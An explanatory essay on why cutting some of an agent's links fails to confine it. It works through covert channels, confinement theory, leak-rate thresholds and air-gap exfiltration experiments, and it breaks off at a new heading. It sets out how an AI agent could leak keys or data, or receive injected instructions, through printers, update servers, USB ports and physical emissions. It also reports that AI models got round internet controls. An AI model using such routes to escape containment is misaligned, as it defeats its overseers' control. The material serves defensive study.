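# Why partial disconnection fails to isolate an agent when other channels remain

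## What partial disconnection is and what counts as a channel

Partial disconnection means cutting some of the links between a computer system and the outside world while leaving others in place. For example, a factory might take its control computers off the internet but keep the line the manufacturer uses to service them. A software company might block a program's access to the web but still let it download the code libraries it needs. Both closed the links that looked dangerous and kept the ones their work depended on, but they may also have left open links that nobody thought about.

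Increasingly, the program on the inside is an agent, meaning a program, often built on an AI model, that takes many actions to complete a task without a person directing each one. An ordinary program uses the links its programmers wrote into it, but an agent chooses its next step from whatever its surroundings permit, so it may be able to use a link that nobody meant it to use. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its own models had got round controls meant to keep them off the internet.

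### Channels

A channel is anything through which information or an effect can pass between an isolated system and the outside. Network cables, memory sticks, shared disks and technicians with laptops are all channels. The main interfaces are the channels that a system's designers meant it to use, such as its network connection. Peripheral channels are incidental to the system's purpose, and people tend to overlook them when they cut links. "Peripheral" refers to how little attention a channel gets, not to how much it can carry.

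A channel's capacity is the greatest rate at which it can carry information, in bits per second. How much protection a low capacity gives depends on the size of what the owner wants to keep in. A twelve-character password takes up about a hundred bits, so a channel of one bit per second could carry it in under two minutes, but would need about 250 years to carry a gigabyte.

A covert channel carries information by a mechanism not intended for communication. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, gave the example of a program's effect on the load of a computer that it shares with others. According to the *covert channel* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's security glossary, the two communicating parties need not exceed their access rights, so setting every permission correctly will not remove the channel.

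An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer and less trusted networks. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to contain whatever runs inside it. Neither is the same as complete isolation, in which every channel that matters for a stated purpose is either shut or below a stated limit.

The standard definition of an air gap allows a channel. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) requires that the two systems have no physical connection and that any logical connection between them be manual. Data can still cross, for example when a person carries a disk across a room. The definition also doesn't explicitly mention radio. In October 2022, members of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body for the certificates that identify websites, discussed adding "or wirelessly" to it. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, replied that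 anything called air-gapped should require physical manipulation to overcome. Most people probably assume the term already guarantees this.

Sandboxes have exceptions too. NIST's *Sandbox* entry describes an environment that keeps software from all system resources "except those for which the software is authorized", and much of what follows depends on those exceptions. For a network, they are usually written as an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations or operations, with everything else refused. An allowlist often governs egress, the traffic leaving an environment. NIST's *allowlist* entry fairly calls the list a matter of "policy decision", since somebody decided that each item was worth including.

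### A laboratory computer

In a hypothetical case, a university laboratory has a computer on which an agent analyses measurements and writes reports. The head of the laboratory decides that the agent should have no contact with the outside. After a technician unplugs the cable connecting the computer to the campus network and, through it, to the internet, everyone calls the machine offline.

The computer still shares a printer with the offices down the corridor. It also has a separate short link to the laboratory's local network, where an update server fetches new software versions from outside vendors and stores them. Its USB port works, and a maintenance contractor comes twice a year with a laptop.

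The printer and the update server are shared services, meaning that both the isolated environment and other systems use them. A shared service can be a channel even if it never forwards a message. NIST's entry for *covert storage channel* describes one party writing to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another party later reading it. Anything that stores information about what one user did and shows some trace of it to another fits that description.

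The update server is also the start of a transitive path, a route to the outside through an intermediate system the agent is allowed to reach. The computer isn't connected to the internet, but it is connected to a machine that is. Lampson's rule of transitivity is an early statement of this problem. It requires any untrusted program that a confined program calls to be confined too.

### Out, in, and effects

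A channel may let information out, let information or instructions in, or let the system change something outside. People who talk about "cutting off" a computer usually mean closing one of these and assume that doing so closes the others.

Shirey's glossary distinguishes passive attacks, which attempt to learn information from a system without affecting its resources, from active attacks, which attempt to alter those resources or affect their operation. A laboratory that worries only about theft of its data overlooks active attacks, such as its agent damaging somebody else's machine, which can happen without any secret leaving the laboratory.

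Incoming traffic also carries risks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from six other countries wrote *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* as guidance for computers that run physical equipment. It uses "contamination" to mean malicious code, compromised data or insecure settings entering a trusted environment. Agents are also exposed to prompt injection, in which text in a document can be followed as an instruction by the agent reading it. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists this among the risks of connecting the company's coding agent, Codex, to the internet.

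The four things left to the laboratory computer look like this:

| What remains | Information out | Information or instructions in | Effects outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer | Printed pages, and any record the printer keeps of its jobs | Status messages | Used paper, delays to other people's jobs |
| Update server | The computer's requests, and any log of them | New software, with whatever it contains | Changes to stored files that other machines later fetch, if the computer may write there |
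| USB port | Files copied to a memory stick | Files and programs on a stick, or a new network link if the device supplies one | Changes to the stick, and through it to the next machine |
| Maintenance contractor | Whatever the contractor sees, copies or carries away | New settings, repair software, the contents of the laptop | Changes to the laptop, and work the contractor does elsewhere |

Every row has an entry in every column, though some entries, such as delayed print jobs, are trivial. The USB port and the contractor deserve more attention than they tend to get. IIoT World's *Removable Media Is Still OT's Biggest Blind Spot* notes that a USB port can take a network adapter as well as a memory stick, and that a vendor's laptop plugged into a control network bypasses the air gap altogether. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and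 Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other departments, lists compromised vendor updates and unrestricted vendor access as routes that intruders have used.

A control can completely block data flowing in one direction and leave the other direction open. A clear example is the data diode, which NIST's *Data Diode* entry defines as a device that lets data travel in only one direction. If a factory installs one so that readings can leave the plant, no instructions can enter through it, but secrets can leave as easily as temperature readings. Installing it the other way round stops secrets from leaving through it but lets harmful instructions in.

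Software sandboxes also have separate channels. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, warns that any setup that allows outbound network traffic can still leak data the agent can read, and that any setup that leaves the project folder writable still lets the agent modify the code in it. Closing one of these channels leaves the other open.

The two controls also depend on each other, so a gap in one can undo the other even when the other is working as intended. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs limits on both files and network. Without the network limit, a compromised agent could send sensitive files out. Without the file limit, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

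Effects on outside systems are the easiest to forget because an action can look harmless from inside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can ask for a person's approval when a call to a connected application advertises side effects, "even when the action isn't a shell command or file change". A sandbox that monitored only commands and files would miss such a call.

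### Cutting by device, by destination and by operation

Partial disconnection also varies in where the cut is made. The laboratory's technician cut by device, removing one cable and leaving everything else in place. If the computer has a built-in wireless card, the card still works. Cutting by device is easy to do and to see, but it disconnects only the hardware someone remembered.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox is a software example of partial disconnection. It restricts the shell commands the agent runs, but according to Anthropic, the agent's file tools, connections to outside tools and automatic scripts still run directly on the host machine. Anthropic therefore does not consider the sandbox sufficient on its own for fully unattended work, and recommends putting the whole process inside a boundary.

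A cut by destination leaves the hardware alone and restricts where traffic may go. The laboratory could have kept its campus cable and had a firewall block every address except the update server's. Codex offers this as an allowlist, with a preset of about seventy domains that programmers commonly need to download and build software. An allowlist limits which machines the agent can contact directly, but not what those machines do with a request or which other machines they contact in turn, and this is how transitive paths arise. The timing of a cut also matters. Codex's internet access is off by default while the agent works, but the scripts that prepare its environment run beforehand with full access, so material from the internet may already be in the environment when the agent starts.

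Cutting by operation means allowing some actions on a channel and forbidding others, most often allowing reading and forbidding writing. OpenAI lets users restrict Codex to types of web request that normally only retrieve data. NIST recommends write-protecting memory sticks where people only need to read the files, and allowlisting devices. NCSC describes network equipment that can distinguish a command to read a value from a command to change one.

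A read-only rule protects the source from changes, but it doesn't protect the reader from what it reads. A write-protected USB stick can still deliver a bad file. Over a network, traffic still goes both ways under a read-only rule, because the laboratory computer has to send the update server a request in order to read from it, and the server may keep a record of that request.

These cuts can and usually should be combined. Letting an agent only read, from one allowlisted server, over a link that is live for an hour a week, leaves it much less access than any of the three limits would alone, but a channel is still open.

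### Chosen, mistaken and unknown channels

Channels stay open for different reasons, and the reason affects what an owner can do about it.

Owners leave some channels open on purpose. The laboratory keeps its connection to the update server because a computer that never gets security fixes is also a risk. NCSC accepts that an isolation plan may need to exempt some data flows, where losing them would create unsafe conditions or cause national-scale damage. Many AI agents use a model that runs on its developer's servers, so they need a channel to those servers. Anthropic states that a user's prompts and the files Claude reads go to the company or another configured provider "with or without a sandbox". Owners can at least limit and monitor the channels they choose to leave open.

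Others are open by mistake. The laboratory's rules might require a block on the USB port that the technician forgot to install. Or the port might be open for a keyboard, and a visitor might use it to charge a phone that shares its mobile connection by default. Checking the machine against the rules would reveal the missing block but might well miss the phone, because the port was supposed to be open and the phone is gone by the afternoon.

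There may also be channels nobody knows about. The shared printer, for example, might contain a radio that appears on no plan of the building. NCSC warns that in industrial networks an unsecured radio link may be missing from the diagrams and still form part of the network's edge, and that a supplied product may contain undocumented devices. Checking against the plan won't find a link the plan omits, so someone has to examine the equipment itself. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

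The categories overlap. The laboratory chose to keep the update server, but the person who made that choice may never have asked what else the server connects to. In that case, the laboratory kept the link deliberately without knowing about the transitive path behind it.

### The claim, and what would count against it

The claim to be tested is that partial disconnection, which means closing a system's main interfaces, does not reliably isolate an agent inside the system while other channels remain open.

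The claim that partial disconnection fails to isolate an agent needs evidence that the channels people leave open are, in practice, wide enough and reachable enough to defeat the purpose of the cut, and that intruders or agents use them. On one reading, the claim is true by definition and not worth testing, because complete isolation requires dealing with every channel that matters. Shirey makes the same point in describing attack trees, which are diagrams of the ways an attacker could reach a goal. Where several branches each lead to the goal, the attacker needs only one. But a branch on a diagram is only a possibility, so the diagram can't supply the evidence the claim needs.

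Several findings would count against the claim that partial disconnection fails to isolate an agent. The remaining channels might be too slow or too unreliable to carry anything that matters. Agents might not use an open channel unless a person directs them to it. The recorded failures might have come from main interfaces that somebody wrongly believed were shut, in which case the cause would be careless work rather than the decision to cut only some channels.

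A good partial disconnection might also hold up under serious attack. One of the three isolation strategies in NCSC's guidance removes a site's external connections except those where hardware controls which way data flows, such as a data diode carrying readings out. The agencies think operators may be able to do this safely. If they are right, a general warning against partial disconnection would be too strong, and the lesson would be to choose carefully what stays connected.

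Partial disconnection can help. Pulling out the campus cable, for example, removes the quickest route to the internet. The dispute is over whether an owner who has done that may treat the agent as isolated and drop other precautions.

The evidence is also biased in both directions. People write up breaches but not uneventful years, which makes partial disconnection look less effective than it is. But a year without a known breach proves little. Lampson observed that there is generally no sign when a program leaks data, and US guidance quoted by Shirey says that in many cases it is "virtually impossible" to know exactly how secure a system is. Deliberate tests of the remaining channels that report both failures and successes therefore deserve more weight than a long record without incidents.

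## Why one remaining channel can undo the rest: the theory of confinement

Computer scientists have studied how to confine a program since the early 1970s, when many people often shared one large computer. Their results explain why closing most of a system's channels guarantees little, and when it still helps. Whether it helps depends mostly on how much the remaining channels can carry and how much loss the owner can tolerate.

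### Lampson's problem

Lampson imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data, perhaps to calculate a company's taxes. The customer can already stop the program from reading unrelated files, but it has to read the tax records to do its job, and the customer wants to be sure it can't pass them on to its author. Lampson called this the confinement problem. An owner who gives an agent confidential files to work on is in much the same position.

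A solution to the confinement problem has to hold for any program, including one written to leak. The program doesn't have to keep working under confinement, and it may get stuck if it tries to escape.

Lampson listed seven ways a service could leak data. It could store the data and return it the next time its author called it. It could write the data to a permanent file, write it to a temporary file that the author reads in time, or send a message to another program. These four are ordinary uses of a computer, and an operating system can block them. The other three are less ordinary. The author receives a bill for the service, and the amount can encode information. Two programs can signal through a file lock, the mechanism that stops one program from reading a file while another is writing it. A program can also vary how heavily it uses the machine, and another program can observe the resulting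 changes in speed.

Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel and the machine's speed a covert one, and classed the rest as storage channels. (Most later writers also count file locks and similar mechanisms as covert.) If the customer restricts the bill's format, it can carry only a few bits or tens of bits, but reducing that to zero is much harder. The machine's speed is a noisy signal and may be a very slow one, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding will get a message through reliably as long as the program has any effect on the machine's speed.

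A rule of total isolation would stop all of this by forbidding a confined program to call any other program, including the operating system. Lampson thought the rule "quite impractical", because harmless-looking requests to the operating system can leak information, and so can work the operating system does without being called, such as dividing processor time between programs. Crowell, Ng and colleagues (2013) point out in *The Confinement Problem* that a totally isolated program would produce no results and use no processor, storage or network. Such a program would be useless, so every practical system leaves some channel open.

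Lampson's transitivity rule relaxes total isolation by letting a confined program call other programs if they are also confined or are trusted not to leak. The operating system can't be confined, so the customer has to trust it, and its developers must list every possible channel and block each one.

The same choice arises for the update server in the laboratory example. The laboratory could confine the server, but then the server could not contact the vendors to get updates. Or the laboratory could trust the server not to pass on anything the agent sends it, which is what it does if it unplugs the campus cable but leaves the server connected.

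Lampson's other proposal, masking, is more useful to an owner who can't cut a link. The customer who calls a confined program determines everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. The customer calculates the bill from the program owner's published prices, as companies do with purchase orders, and the program's owner can refuse the job but can't set the amount. The operating system handles the covert channels by making the program's visible behaviour match what the customer specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses.

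In the laboratory, masking might mean requesting the same list of software from the update server at the same time every night, whatever the agent is doing. The agent couldn't use those requests to send anything, but the link would stay connected, so a bad update could still come in.

### The cost of closing covert channels

Lampson conceded that enforcing masking might be expensive, and suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels as a cheaper alternative for customers who can accept some leakage. Lipner, of the MITRE Corporation, took up the question of cost in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975). He proposed a way to prove that an operating system prevents leaks through storage, and a separate scheme for covert channels that depend on a program's sense of time.

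The scheme gives each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity. A calculation then always appears to take the same time, so a program can't tell how busy the others are. But the programs still share a processor, and their users can time the delays with a watch. According to Purdue University's *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, a lecture on this literature, Lipner concluded that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little loss of efficiency. Closing covert channels carries an unreasonable performance penalty, and may be impossible where programs share physical resources.

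A developer of Multics, an early shared operating system, came to a similar view after a colleague demonstrated one of these channels. The account on Multicians, a website about the system, concludes that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel". If one program may have to wait because of what another is doing, the wait carries information. Preventing this requires dividing the resource in advance, which leaves each part idle whenever its assigned user has nothing to do.

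*Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) analyzes a database that holds copies of its records at several levels of secrecy. An update succeeds only if every user involved accepts it, so a user with access to secrets could signal to one without access by accepting or refusing updates. One countermeasure is to add random refusals, which make each refusal less informative but also block honest updates. By the paper's formula, if fifteen users each refuse 10% of the time, an honest update needs about five attempts on average. At 30% it needs about 210, so the database becomes unusable long before the signal disappears.

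Reliability can also be a reason to leave a channel open. In *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, Kang and Moskowitz considered a link that should carry messages only from a less secret system to a more secret one. The sender needs acknowledgements to know whether its messages arrived, but the more secret system can send information back by varying when it replies. Their device, the Pump, sits between the two systems and randomizes the timing of the acknowledgements, which limits the return channel without removing it.

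Some researchers thought the field had given up too early. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, argued that designers could avoid covert channels entirely by giving each level of secrecy its own processors and sharing only specially designed disks and network units. The simplest version shares no hardware and so has no covert channels, but people have to copy data between machines by hand, and Proctor and Neumann warned that complicated copying procedures would make accidental leaks frequent. According to Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, nobody built their more efficient shared-disk design. Their argument shows that closing every covert channel may be possible in principle, but it would mean giving up most of what makes a shared computer attractive.

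### Noninterference

Lampson's rules describe how to build a confined system, and *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines what such a system has to achieve. Under its definition, one group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see.

The definition in symbols needs four pieces of notation (slightly simplified here from the original):

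- G is the group to be confined, and G′ is the group that must notice nothing.
- w is a sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it.
- P_G(w) is the same sequence with every command from G deleted.
- out(w, u) is what user u sees after the system has carried out w.

G does not interfere with G′ if, for every sequence w and every user u in G′,

out(w, u) = out(P_G(w), u).

Suppose G is the laboratory's agent and G′ is the people in the offices down the corridor. In one sequence, the agent prints a forty-page report, then somebody in an office checks the printer and sees that it is busy. If the agent's command is deleted from the sequence, the printer shows as ready. The results differ, so the agent interferes with the offices. One such sequence disproves noninterference, but a proof of noninterference must cover every possible sequence.

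Nobody can check every sequence of commands one at a time, so Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, set out a method that checks single steps instead. It groups all the states that look alike to a given user. First, states that look alike to the user must give that user the same outputs. Second, the same command, applied to two states that look alike to the user, must lead to two states that also look alike to the user. Third, a command from anyone who mustn't interfere with the user must leave the state looking the same to that user. If all three conditions hold, the system is noninterfering for every sequence.

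The definition forbids any visible effect, so it covers harmful effects as well as leaks. It works in one direction at a time, so testing whether outsiders can influence the agent requires swapping the two groups.

Noninterference is also all or nothing, so partial disconnection does not satisfy it. A laboratory with five open channels still fails the test after closing four of them.

Noninterference seems too strict a test. *Noninterference and Nondeducibility*, a Purdue University lecture, gives the example of a secret message combined with a random string of the same length and then sent to an outsider. The system fails the test because what the outsider sees depends on the message, even though the outsider can't learn anything from it. A weaker property called nondeducibility accepts this system, because every message remains possible given what the outsider saw. But it would also accept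 the system if the "random" string were almost all zeros, in which case the outsider could guess most of the message. Neither definition measures how much information gets out, which an owner needs to know when deciding which links to cut.

### The system as a graph

An agent's connections can be drawn as a graph, with each machine, device and person as a point and each channel as an arrow in the direction it can carry information. Isolating the agent requires removing a cut set, which is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no route from the agent to the outside. Removing most of a cut set isn't enough. With its campus cable gone, the laboratory computer still has routes through the printer, the update server, the USB port and the contractor, and closing any three of them leaves the fourth open.

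The capacity of a cut set is the sum of the capacities of its arrows, and the cut set with the smallest capacity is the minimum cut. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the greatest possible flow from one point to another equals the capacity of the minimum cut between them. An agent can't send information out faster than that, however it combines its routes.

The narrowest point on a route can lie beyond the agent's own machine. Suppose the laboratory's link to the update server carries 100 million bits per second, but a filter on the far side of the server lets out only a thousand. The whole route then carries only a thousand bits per second. An owner can therefore sometimes limit what leaves through a shared service without changing the agent's connection to it, provided the service has no other way out.

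Peripheral channels can also carry a lot of data. A contractor who visits twice a year and leaves each time with a full one-terabyte drive carries away, on average, about half a million bits per second, five hundred times as much as the filtered route through the server, though data may take up to six months to leave.

Now suppose that the owner removes a network link of one gigabit per second (a billion bits) and overlooks a channel of one kilobit per second (a thousand bits). The minimum cut falls by a factor of about a million. The effect again depends on the size of the secret:

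| What leaves | Size in bits | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 256 | Under a millionth of a second | About a quarter of a second |
| A page of text | About 24,000 | 24 millionths of a second | 24 seconds |
| A one-megabyte document | 8 million | 8 thousandths of a second | 2.2 hours |
| One terabyte of data | 8 trillion | 2.2 hours | About 250 years |

Removing the link protects the terabyte very well but does almost nothing for the key, because the owner won't notice and react within a quarter of a second. The same holds for harmful commands sent in the other direction, since an instruction to delete a file or switch off a pump can be shorter than a key. Partial disconnection is therefore reasonable protection for large collections of data but poor protection for passwords, keys or anything a short command can damage.

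The graph can make a system look leakier than it is. A route from the agent to the outside carries information only if every machine along it passes something on. Goguen and Meseguer objected to methods that chain together every potential flow, because such methods produce many cases that can't occur. The capacity of the minimum cut is the most that could flow, and a well-designed server in the middle might pass on much less.

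Rushby described an encryption device placed between a private system and a public network. The body of each message goes through the encryption unit, but the address has to bypass it unencrypted because the network's switches need to read it. The security policy allows only two routes across, the encryption unit and the bypass. Even a perfect proof that there is no third route doesn't establish what the bypass might carry, and Rushby treated the behaviour of the two permitted components as a separate problem.

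An owner who leaves an approved link in place likewise has to check that there are no other routes and that the approved one carries only what it should. Even the first check can go wrong. One early method was to remove the approved channels from the design and prove that what remained was isolated, but according to Rushby, later work found a subtle flaw in this method.

### Twenty channels, each probably closed

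Owners also make mistakes when closing channels. If a system has 20 channels and each attempt to close one works 99% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that all 20 are closed is 0.99^20, or about 82%. If each attempt works 95% of the time, the probability is about 36%. To be 99% sure of closing all 20, the owner would need each attempt to work about 99.95% of the time.

These reliabilities are only illustrations, and the failures are probably not independent. The same technician probably closes several channels using the same checklist, and one software update can reset several settings. Failures with a common cause tend to happen together, which raises the chance that all the channels are closed. In the extreme case, where a bad checklist causes every failure, all 20 are closed 99% of the time and all 20 are open the other 1%. So 82% is probably too low for most owners,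 but a failure may leave many channels open at once.

Dependence can also lower the probability that everything is closed. Staff who lose their network connection may start carrying files on memory sticks, so that closing one channel opens another. A technician with only one afternoon may do some of the jobs well at the expense of the rest. At 99% reliability the effect is small, because twenty failure chances of 1% add up to 20%, so the probability that everything is closed can't fall below 80%. At 95% reliability the failure chances add up to 100%, and the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 95%, depending on how the failures are related.

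The calculation also covers only the channels on the owner's list. If a twenty-first channel exists that nobody knows about, and nothing else happens to close it, the probability that every channel is closed is zero, however carefully the technician handled the other twenty. Beyond a certain point, an owner probably gains more from looking for missing channels than from closing the known ones more reliably.

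### How slow is slow enough

If some channels have to stay open, someone has to decide how much they may carry. The best-known attempt is in the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book, which graded computers for handling secret material. It first appeared in August 1983, and the department adopted it with a few changes as a standard in December 1985, according to the National Computer Security Center, in *The Rainbow Books*. The Orange Book's chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* gives three figures, shown here with the time each rate would need to carry a 256-bit key:

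| Rate | What the guideline recommends | Time to carry a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | "High"; systems with several levels of secrecy should not contain such channels | Under 3 seconds |
| Below 1 bit per second | Acceptable "in most application environments" | More than about 4 minutes |
| Above 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to record use of the channel, wherever possible | Under about 43 minutes |

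The upper figure came from the speed of computer terminals at the time, many of which ran at about 100 bits per second. It seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak data as fast as a common terminal could print it. Millen's history traces the figure to a model of teletype. The lower figure is a compromise with performance, since slowing a covert channel often slows legitimate users too. Neither figure is based on the size or value of what might leak.

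The thresholds were also less strict than they may look. Millen recalled that there were "never any requirements, just guidelines". Proctor and Neumann do describe one bit per second as a limit that designs had to meet, for storage channels from grade B2 upwards and for timing channels as well from B3. But the guideline itself says that getting every channel below that rate may be impractical in some systems, and recommends recording the channels' use instead.

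The obvious criticism of the guideline is that even a slow channel can quickly leak something as short as a key. Millen asked how long a 512-bit encryption key would stay secret at one bit per second, and the answer is under nine minutes. The total leaked also depends on how long the channel is used. At one bit per second, a channel carries 86,400 bits in a day, enough for about 1,800 words of English, so an agent that runs unattended for weeks could send out a good deal over a channel that the guideline considers acceptable.

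Adding noise changes little. Proctor and Neumann considered a channel that carries about one bit every seventeen minutes and gets a quarter of the bits wrong. If the answer to a yes-or-no question were sent repeatedly over this channel, the receiver would be 99% sure of it after about five hours. They concluded that low rates and noise postpone a leak without preventing it. They did allow for exceptions, where a slow channel is tolerable because the secret expires before it gets out. The clearest is military information that stops being secret within hours.

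Moskowitz and Kang found a deeper problem with capacity in its technical sense, since it is a long-run average and a poor guide to how quickly the first few bits get through. They described a channel whose first bit takes one unit of time to send, with the time doubling for each bit after that. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the average rate, n/(2ⁿ − 1), approaches zero as n grows. The channel therefore has zero capacity, yet it delivers a four-bit message without error in 15 units. If a unit is a millisecond, 20 bits take about 17 minutes and 40 bits take about 35 years. A simpler example is a channel that carries 100 bits without error in the first instant and only noise afterwards, which also has zero capacity.

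They proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. It specifies how many bits may leak, in how much time, and how accurately. For a laboratory protecting a twelve-character password, the rule might be that no channel may deliver even half of the password correctly within a year. Such a rule is harder to test than a limit on capacity, but it is based on what the owner wants to protect, and a limit on a remaining channel would be hard to defend without that basis.

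### What the theory can't show

An owner can't use these results to find out which channels a real machine has. A proof covers only what its author put into the model, and Goguen and Meseguer acknowledged that people could presumably get information in ways their model didn't cover. Millen, for example, had just correctly proved that an experimental operating system kernel satisfied the leading security model of the day when the kernel's designer told him about a channel the model didn't include. A program could signal to another by using up the disk quota.

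Sometimes a proof of isolation leaves out a channel deliberately. Rushby (1982), in *Proof of Separability*, defined isolation between users of a shared machine in terms of the sequence of changes each user sees, ignoring how long each display lasts. Under this definition, a user who sees 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 has seen the same thing as one who sees 1, 2, 3. Rushby explained that the methods available couldn't rule out timing channels. But anyone who read only that the system had been proved isolated would think they had been ruled out. Rushby also noted that attempts to break into real systems tended to succeed through low-level details, such as the handling of input and output devices, which the usual proofs left out.

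Systematic searches help find channels. One method lists every resource that programs share, then marks which operations can change it and which can detect the change. Crowell and colleagues say it gives better assurance than earlier, improvised searches, but no guarantee. Automated tools that trace information through a design can also miss channels, and Millen recalled that they reported some that didn't exist. An owner who relies on these tools may spend money closing imaginary channels while a real one stays open.

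The theory also can't show whether anything will use an open channel. Lampson's problem concerns an arbitrary program, so a solution has to withstand the worst possible one, though most programs are nothing like the worst case. According to Millen, using a covert channel in a shared computer requires a hidden program that finds, encodes and slowly sends out the sensitive data, and a second program that receives it, without setting off an alarm. An owner might reasonably judge that unlikely.

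This objection is much weaker for ordinary channels. An agent that can write files to a shared server doesn't need an accomplice running at the same time, because the files remain for someone to read later. It can also damage another machine without any receiver. The update server and the USB port are therefore more worrying than the speed of a shared processor, even though all of them count as channels in the theory.

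Millen's only answer to whether anyone had ever used covert channels maliciously was the "Yes" that the security expert Bob Morris gave at a workshop. Morris may well have known of cases, but without details we cannot tell how often this had happened or what it had required.

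## Laboratory experiments on air-gapped computers

Lampson's point that a program can signal through anything it affects also applies to the computer it runs on. A working computer gives off heat, light, sound, vibration and electromagnetic waves, all of which depend partly on what its programs are doing. More than a decade of experiments has shown that a program can use these to get information out of a computer that has no network connection. It is far less clear how much this should worry the computer's owner.

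### What the experiments test

*Air-Gap Covert Channels* (Carrara, 2016), a doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa, defines an air-gap covert channel as an unintentional channel between systems that are physically and electronically isolated from each other. Most of the thesis concerns computers with unmodified hardware. Most owners have such computers, so the findings are more relevant to air gaps in general than findings from a computer with a hidden radio transmitter would be.

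*A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) compares sixteen channels of this kind. For all of them, it assumes that the isolated computers connect to each other only by cable, with Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and other radios unused, that hostile code is already running on one of them, and that nothing interferes with the signal on its way to the receiver. Ruling out radios makes this a fair test of an air gap, because the result can't be due to a forgotten wireless card. The other two assumptions make an attack easier than it would be in a real office.

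A computer can also leak information without any hostile code, because its normal work produces signals that an eavesdropper can intercept. *Whispering devices*, a separate survey of these unintended emissions, ranks the electromagnetic ones as the most critical. An owner who wants to confine an agent has to worry mainly about deliberate signalling, though, because a program can choose to send something valuable, such as a password, while an eavesdropper gets only what the machine happens to emit.

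### Reported rates and distances

Reported data rates vary widely between channels. Heat carries at most eight bits an hour. In Carrara's tests, sound carried hundreds of bits per second without people nearby noticing, and thousands when nobody was there to hear it. *TrojPix*, a 2026 paper from Shandong University, reported an electromagnetic channel with a peak rate of 8.1 million bits per second and a maximum range of 208 metres.

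Park and colleagues mostly give the time needed to send 256 bits, converted here into bits per second. They propose few defences, so some entries in the last column instead give limits they report, which an owner could exploit. The suggestion to use fibre-optic cables comes from SC Media's *New TrojPix technique uses screen pixels to exfiltrate data from air-gapped computers* (2026).

| Medium | Reported rate | Greatest reported distance | Defence, or limit an owner can exploit |
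|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic waves | 1 to 400 bits per second in the survey; 8.1 million in 2026 | 7 m in the survey; 208 m in 2026 | Metal shielding, jamming, fibre-optic video cables |
| Light | About 3 to 4,000 bits per second | About 30 m | Needs a clear line of sight |
| Sound | About 0.1 to 130 bits per second in the survey; thousands in Carrara | About 8 m in the survey; nearly 20 m in other work | Removing speakers and microphones; background noise also interferes |
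| Magnetic fields | About 5 to 40 bits per second | 1.5 m | Short range; ordinary metal shielding does not help |
| Power line | About 1 to 10 bits per second | The length of the line | Needs physical access to the building's wiring |
| Vibration | About 0.5 bits per second | About 2 m | Depends heavily on the surface between the machines |
| Heat | 1 to 8 bits per hour | 40 cm between two computers; a thermal camera can detect changes from over 10 m | Short range between computers |

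The highest rate and the greatest distance in a row of the table often come from different experiments, so it would be a mistake to combine them. The Shandong researchers, for example, measured their peak rate and maximum range separately, according to The Hacker News' *New TrojPix Attack Leaks Data From Air-Gapped Systems via Video Cable Emissions* (2026). The rate at 208 metres was presumably much lower than the peak of 8.1 million bits per second.

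Even so, the Shandong result weakens the argument that such channels are too slow to leak large collections of data. Owners could reasonably rely on that argument before, because most earlier channels ran at bits or kilobits per second. Carrara's examples of what they could leak were text, recorded audio and encryption keys. At the new peak rate, leaking a gigabyte would take less than seventeen minutes.

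Thirteen of the sixteen channels in the survey only carry information out of the isolated computer. A hostile program using one of these can't receive new instructions, so it has to decide for itself what to send and when. The other three channels (heat, one of the sound channels and one of the light channels) can also carry information in. Eight bits an hour might be enough for a short command that both sides had agreed on beforehand.

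Each defence closes only one medium. A secure site may ban speakers under what the survey calls an "audio gap" policy, but other parts of a computer also make noise. A metal enclosure blocks radio waves, but low-frequency magnetic fields pass through it. An owner who blocked each channel in the table separately would need about as many defences as there are rows. It is probably easier to target the two conditions that nearly all the experiments share, which are hostile code on the machine and a receiver nearby.

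### Hostile code already on the machine

All sixteen channels depend on a program that is already on the isolated computer and signals deliberately. The Hacker News points out that the Shandong technique is a way to get stolen data out, not a way in. Anyone who uses such a channel must therefore have already crossed the air gap once, perhaps with an infected memory stick or through a supplier's software. Keeping hostile code off the machine defeats every channel in the table, and SC Media calls this the most important countermeasure.

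That advice is less useful to the owner of an AI agent, who has put the agent on the machine on purpose. If the agent turns out to pursue something its owner doesn't want, or falls for a prompt injection, the experimenters' condition is met without anyone smuggling anything in.

The agent might not need special permissions either. The Shandong technique requires neither administrator rights nor hardware changes, and Park and colleagues report that several older techniques also work with an ordinary user's permissions. Many coding agents can write and run programs with these permissions. A stricter sandbox that denied the agent's programs access to the necessary hardware might remove some of these channels without changes to the room.

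But the experimenters have shown what a program can do when it is designed to signal. An agent analysing laboratory measurements has no such design, and measuring a channel's rate doesn't establish whether the agent would look for a physical channel without being told to.

### A receiver within range

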